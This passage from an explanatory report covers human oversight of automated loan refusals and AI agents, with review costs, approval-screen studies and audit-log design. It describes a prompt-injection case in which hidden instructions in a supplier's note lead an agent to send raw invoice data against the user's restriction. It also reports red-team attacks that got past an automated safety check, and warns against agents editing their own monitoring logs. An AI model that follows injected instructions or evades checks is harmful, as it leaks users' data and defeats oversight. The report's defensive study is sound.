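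The auditor can limit how much data the test collects. The document system already recorded file openings for security, so the lender doesn't need cameras or software that records every keystroke. One month's data is enough to find a practice that affects thousands of cases, and the report can describe the routes that cases took without naming officers. The lender would need to identify individuals only to investigate something specific, such as whether an officer shared a password or somebody stole it.

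The batches and the timer account for 5,100 of the 6,000 cases, or 85%. The auditor could have found both using only the times in the queue and review logs, with a code in place of each officer's name.

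## How to repair the control and its record

The lender now knows that a qualified officer examined only 300 of May's 6,000 recommended refusals in time. Before it chooses a permanent repair, it should switch off the timer, remove the "select all" box and stop temporary staff from approving cases. The officers will still be able to review only 300 files a month, so thousands of applicants will wait. If the lender decides it can't keep them waiting, the head of credit can sign an explicit exception with an end date, provided the law allows refusals without a review.

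The lender should also help the people it has already refused. About 228 of the 5,700 applicants whose files no qualified officer read in May should have received a loan. Rereading all 5,700 files would take 1,140 hours. To start with less work, the lender could run a program that compares each applicant's bank deposits with the income the model used, and have officers reread the files where the two differ. That would find the misread income in case 20568 but miss a repaid debt that the model had counted as outstanding.

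### Five repairs and what they cost

| Repair | For it | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Add qualified reviewers | It keeps the promise to applicants | It costs the most, and the new reviewers can also stop paying attention |
| Review fewer cases, chosen by stakes and reversibility | Officers have time for the cases where they can do most good | Somebody has to choose the cases, and the other applicants get no review |
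| Call the control on-the-loop and review a sample | It is cheap, quick and true | It makes the description accurate without stopping many more errors |
| Replace routine approvals with an automated check | It covers every case and doesn't get tired | It catches only the kinds of error that someone built it to find |
| Stop automating the decision | It removes the model's mistakes | Officers make mistakes too, and they would have to decide every application |

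At 12 minutes a case, reviewing all 6,000 refusals takes 1,200 hours a month, 20 times as many as the officers have now. If an officer can spend 120 hours a month on reviews, the lender needs ten officers. At €50 an hour, they would cost €60,000 a month. Reviewing a tenth of the cases takes 120 hours and costs €6,000 a month.

The benefit depends on how the lender picks that tenth. The figures below assume that the model is wrong in 4% of recommended refusals and that officers catch half the errors in the cases they review, as they seemed to in May. In the third row, the deposit program and a few simple rules pick out 600 doubtful cases that contain 150 of the 240 wrong refusals. The 150 is invented, and the lender would have to measure the real number.

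| Cases that officers read | Hours a month | Wrong refusals stopped | Hours per wrong refusal stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, as in May | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| 600 at random | 120 | 12 | 10 |
| 600 doubtful cases | 120 | 75 | 1.6 |
| All 6,000 | 1,200 | 120 | 10 |

Reviewing a random tenth of the cases costs less than reviewing them all, but it stops only a tenth as many errors, so the cost per error stopped is the same. Choosing the cases well lets reviewers stop more errors per hour, but 5,400 applicants still get no review, including 90 who should have received a loan. Full review costs €500 for each wrong refusal stopped, and the lender gains a good customer each time, so it could pay for itself if a typical loan earns more than €500.

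Stakes and reversibility matter as well as doubt. A lender that discovers its mistake a week later can still offer the loan. That may be good enough for someone replacing a sofa, but someone who needed the money to secure a flat may have lost the flat by then. Holding every refusal letter for two days would make the refusals easier to reverse. It would also make the unread cases on-the-loop, as they are labelled, rather than out-of-the-loop, because an officer who found a run of errors could stop the remaining letters.

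The law may rule out the easier repairs. In the EU, the lender would need to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR to issue refusals that nobody reviews. If none applies, relabelling the control would only make the breach easier to see. The lender would also have to change its policy and its refusal letters before it stopped reviewing every case.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily make decisions fairer. TechDispatch describes field experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some saw recommendations from one that wasn't, and others saw none. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. If a lender reprimands officers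 for approving loans that go bad but never for turning away good customers, any officers it adds will soon learn to agree with refusals.

Ending automation makes sense if the model is bad enough. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that if a system often needs a person to step in to prevent harm, the organisation should reconsider its design or use. TechDispatch goes further and argues that organisations shouldn't use reviewers to make up for a system that breaks the law or violates fundamental rights. The lender could also end automation for only one group. If most errors concern self-employed applicants and 500 of them apply each month, officers could decide those applications themselves in about 100 hours a month.

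### The dispute over approving each action

The case for replacing routine approvals comes mainly from companies that build AI agents. Anthropic made its automated check the default after testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, made a related argument when the US government asked for advice on securing agents. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (Ryland, Goodman and MacDermid, 2026) summarises that response and warns that if every action needs approval, reviewers may start approving by reflex, which shifts liability to "humans who have been placed in a position to fail".

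Ryland and colleagues would keep a human decision for actions with serious consequences, such as moving money, changing valuable production data or sending sensitive information outside the company. For each type of operation, the company would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the person and the agent consistently agreed over time, the company would move that type of operation from approval beforehand to review afterwards, and eventually to full autonomy. It could also reverse these steps, and some limits should probably stay for the foreseeable future.

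Long tasks make the problem worse. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said an agent with a 0.1% error rate would have about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 rounds of work without an error. If the errors are independent, the figure is closer to 37%. A person who had to approve all 1,000 rounds would very likely stop reading them. Garman was introducing Greenlight, a product that uses automated reasoning to keep agents within set rules, so AWS has a commercial interest here, as does Anthropic.

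Developers can also attack an automated check repeatedly and then improve it. Apollo Research, a safety company, gave Anthropic artificial attacks that had got past Anthropic's check. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again, including with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. Testing human reviewers that thoroughly would use much of the time they have for real cases.

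The main objection to a lender dropping the review is that the applicant would lose it without having agreed to. A programmer who stops answering prompts has chosen the risk, which is mostly to their own work. Applicants also have legal rights, which still apply when officers find the work repetitive. Accountability is a weaker objection. Somebody has to answer for a refusal, but an officer who never read the file can't explain it, and the lender could instead make the head of credit answerable for the whole process.

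The companies still keep human review for important actions. Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that, after a series of outages, Amazon added checks by senior engineers for changes made with AI's help. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

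Reviewers' agreement with a model is also useful evidence for giving it more autonomy only if they reached their judgements independently. The lender's model would look ready for full autonomy on May's record of 99.9% agreement, although the officers had hardly read any files. Recording outcomes helps with agents that delete files, because somebody will notice, but the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

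The evidence about repetition is a good reason to ask people for fewer approvals, but not to drop the ones that protect someone else. Both companies want people to decide the high-stakes cases. At a lender, a refusal may be routine for the officer but is rarely routine for the applicant, so the officer's workload shouldn't determine which cases count as high-stakes.

### Making reviewers judge first

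Reviewers are more likely to judge independently if they record an opinion before they see the model's output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an experiment with 199 people, some of whom got suggestions from an AI system. Three of the designs they tested made people think before accepting a suggestion, and one of these asked people to make their own decision first. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so the lender's officers may complain about a screen even if it improves their reviews.

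That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judging first. TechDispatch also says that delaying the recommendation can reduce over-reliance, and gives AI-assisted radiology as an example. It cites a 2021 study by Gaube and colleagues, but that study examined how wrong advice affected doctors' diagnoses and didn't test whether it matters if the advice comes before or after a first opinion. The idea is plausible and easy to try, but the lender should test it with known errors before relying on it.

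At the lender, hiding the score wouldn't be enough, because the officers' queue contains only recommended refusals, so an officer knows the recommendation before opening a file. The lender would also have to mix in applications that the model recommended granting. Adding 150 of them to 600 refusals would raise the monthly reading time from 120 to 150 hours, and might turn up some loans the lender shouldn't make.

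### Screens that state the consequence

An approval screen can also help by showing what an action would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and nothing in that request looks wrong.

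In a study published in November 2026, 80 volunteers each saw one of four screen designs, with 20 people per design. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
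| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The fourth screen quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact file and recipient, and stated above the buttons that the file came from raw invoice rows. It linked this statement to the steps that supported it and left the reviewer to decide whether sending the file would break the restriction.

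Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the evidence that rearranging it helps is much weaker. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the fourth screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the third, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

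Reviewers at work may do worse than these volunteers, who had good reason to stay alert because half the requests they saw were unsafe. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. They also rejected more of the safe ones, though the study was too small to tell whether rearranging the facts contributed to this.

In a separate test, the researchers had software block suspicious actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs per agent with hidden malicious instructions, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 and the other's from 58 to 7. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The software relied on a complete record of what the agent had done and a clear statement of what the user had forbidden. Without that statement, it caught 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. Hossain and colleagues suggest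 that software should block what it can recognise and pass the cases it can't judge to a person, with a note of what is missing.

For case 20568, the lender's screen could show the income the model used, €1,450 a month, beside the €2,650 that the bank statements show and the policy minimum of €1,800. It could also state above the buttons that approving will send a refusal based on the lower figure. An officer still has to open the statements to see whether the deposits are income. TechDispatch cites some research in which explanations made people rely less on a system and some in which people relied on it more. Hossain and colleagues conclude from such work that explanations should make a claim easier to check, which is a good test for any text the lender adds.

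### Sampling and institutionalised distrust

TechDispatch accepts sampling where nobody could review every decision, but points out that sampling usually finds a mistake after the harm has happened, and that people outside the sample may never learn of mistakes in their own cases. It recommends choosing samples that represent different groups, checking risky or uncertain cases more closely, being open about the sampling method, and using what reviewers find to improve the system and the reviewers' training.

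The lender needs to review a random sample as well as the doubtful cases, because otherwise it would never learn which errors its selection misses. In the example above, the 5,400 unselected cases contain 90 wrong refusals. Reading a random 100 of the unselected cases would take 20 hours, and there is about a 19% chance that the sample would contain no wrong refusals. The lender should therefore combine several months of results before concluding that the selection works.

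For critical decisions, TechDispatch suggests the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks the first. The second reviewer can see the first one's decision, or both can decide separately. Separate decisions are better for finding errors, because the second reviewer isn't tempted to agree. If two officers each caught half the errors independently, together they would stop about 112 of the 150 wrong refusals in the doubtful cases, up from 75 with one officer. The real gain would be smaller than 37, because officers with the same training will miss some of the same errors. The second review would take another 120 hours. Spending those hours on 600 unselected files would stop only about five wrong refusals.

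Occasional test cases may also help keep reviewers alert. In X-ray screening, Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable times and gives the screener immediate feedback on whether they caught them. After the audit, the lender could use its seeded errors in the same way and send the results to the officer rather than the officer's manager.

"Institutionalised distrust" means designing oversight on the assumption that the people doing it may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. TechDispatch sets out six principles by Johann Laux:

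1. Organisations justify in a detailed report why they need the system.
2. Supervisors serve limited terms or rotate.
3. Several people or bodies share decisions.
4. Each body has a narrow mandate.
5. People can challenge the results in court.
6. Organisations disclose how oversight works, including whether it is genuine or merely symbolic and how well it performed in tests.

The second and last principles would have helped the lender most. A different person running the test each year would have less reason to protect earlier results, and publishing an effective coverage of 5% would have embarrassed the lender enough to force a change. Laux says that the principles don't guarantee safe systems, and TechDispatch warns that they may fail if the organisation's norms are biased. The principles are proposals, and TechDispatch reports no trial of the whole set.

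The European Data Protection Supervisor turned some of this advice into a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) for EU institutions. According to DLA Piper, it covers whether an organisation trains its operators, keeps logs, handles appeals, looks for the root cause of failures and gives operators the authority to suspend the system. DLA Piper recommends that buyers ask suppliers similar questions before signing a contract, including whether the decision path can be reconstructed and how quickly somebody can pause the system. The lender should get answers to both questions before it buys another review queue.

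Checklists can also become a formality, so the lender should repeat the main tests a few months after the repair, when the novelty has worn off. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of how well human control works, because without it oversight might even make things worse for the people affected.

### A record that shows the decision path

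Because the old log recorded only that somebody or something had set a case to "approved", the new one should record the steps that led there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this chain of steps "decision–action lineage". It runs from the source data through the recommendation, decision and action to their effect, with required fields at each stage. Where possible, the lender should fill these fields from systems that directly record what happened, because an officer can tick a "file examined" box without opening the file.

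| What the entry should record | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| Who acted, and under whose authority | Personal login and the current list of authorised reviewers |
| What the screen displayed, including the model's version and score | Review software |
| Which documents the reviewer opened, and when | Document system |
| How many cases the same action decided | Review software |
| The reviewer's judgement before seeing the recommendation | Reviewer, with the time fixed by the software |
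| The final decision and the reviewer's own reason | Reviewer |
| Any exception, who approved it and when it ends | Signed exception |
| What happened next | Letter, loan and payment systems |

An approval should apply only to the version of the decision the reviewer saw. If the applicant's income or the loan amount changes afterwards, the software should request a new approval. The last field matters most when a reviewer rejects the automated decision, because a workflow can record the rejection and still carry out the decision. At the lender, the entry should stay open until the refusal letter has been blocked and the loan offer has been sent.

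For case 20568, the middle column shows what an accurate log would have recorded in May, and the last column shows a real review of the same application.

| Field | Entry in May | Same click, accurate entry | Entry after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | r.meyer | R. Meyer, credit officer | R. Meyer, credit officer |
| Authority | Blank | May grant or refuse this loan | May grant or refuse this loan |
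| Displayed | Blank | One row in a list; model 4.2, refuse | File first; model 4.2, refuse, shown at 10:14 |
| Opened | Blank | Nothing | Application and three bank statements, from 10:02 |
| Batch size | Blank | 50 | 1 |
| First judgement | Blank | None | Grant, 10:13 |
| Decision | Approved | Refusal approved without examination | Refusal rejected, loan granted, 10:15 |
| Reason | Income below policy minimum | Copied from the model | Statements show €2,650 a month; model used €1,450 |
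| Exception | Blank | None authorised | None |
| Effect | Blank | Refusal letter posted | Refusal letter blocked; offer sent at 11:02 |

The accurate entry for May wouldn't have helped the applicant by itself, but a weekly report of such entries would have shown 4,200 refusals "approved without examination". The head of credit would then have had to approve the practice openly or end it.

With the new fields, the lender can estimate effective coverage each month by counting the cases in which an authorised reviewer opened the necessary documents and decided before the letter went out. Ryland and colleagues add that an agent shouldn't be able to change the logs used to monitor it, for the same reason that companies don't let employees edit their own audit logs. The lender should also prevent the review team from changing the logs used to monitor its work.

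The lender can add a dated correction to each old entry, with the reason and the name of the person making the correction. It shouldn't rewrite the entries themselves, because changing 5,700 approvals to "unreviewed" would destroy evidence of what the log showed at the time.

### What the record costs in privacy

The audit collected one month of data about the officers, but the new record would collect it permanently. The record would also hold applicants' bank details, and its field for the first judgement would show every case an officer initially got wrong. That field is useful only if officers answer honestly. If managers use it in appraisals, officers will learn to guess what the model recommended.

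The lender can store a reference to the exact version of each bank statement instead of another copy, and it can hide sensitive details that the officer doesn't need. DLA Piper also recommends checking that such details are hidden. If routine reports identify officers by code, someone outside the credit department should keep the list of names, since an applicant's complaint or a court case may require an officer's name.

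How long to keep the record is harder to settle, because a detailed record protects an applicant who complains two years later but also lets the lender study an officer's habits over those two years. A reasonable compromise is to keep what is needed to explain a refusal for as long as the applicant can challenge it, and to delete finer details, such as how long each page stayed open, after the regular tests. The lender would lose some evidence about how carefully an officer read an old file, but would still know who decided, what that person opened and whether the decision took effect.
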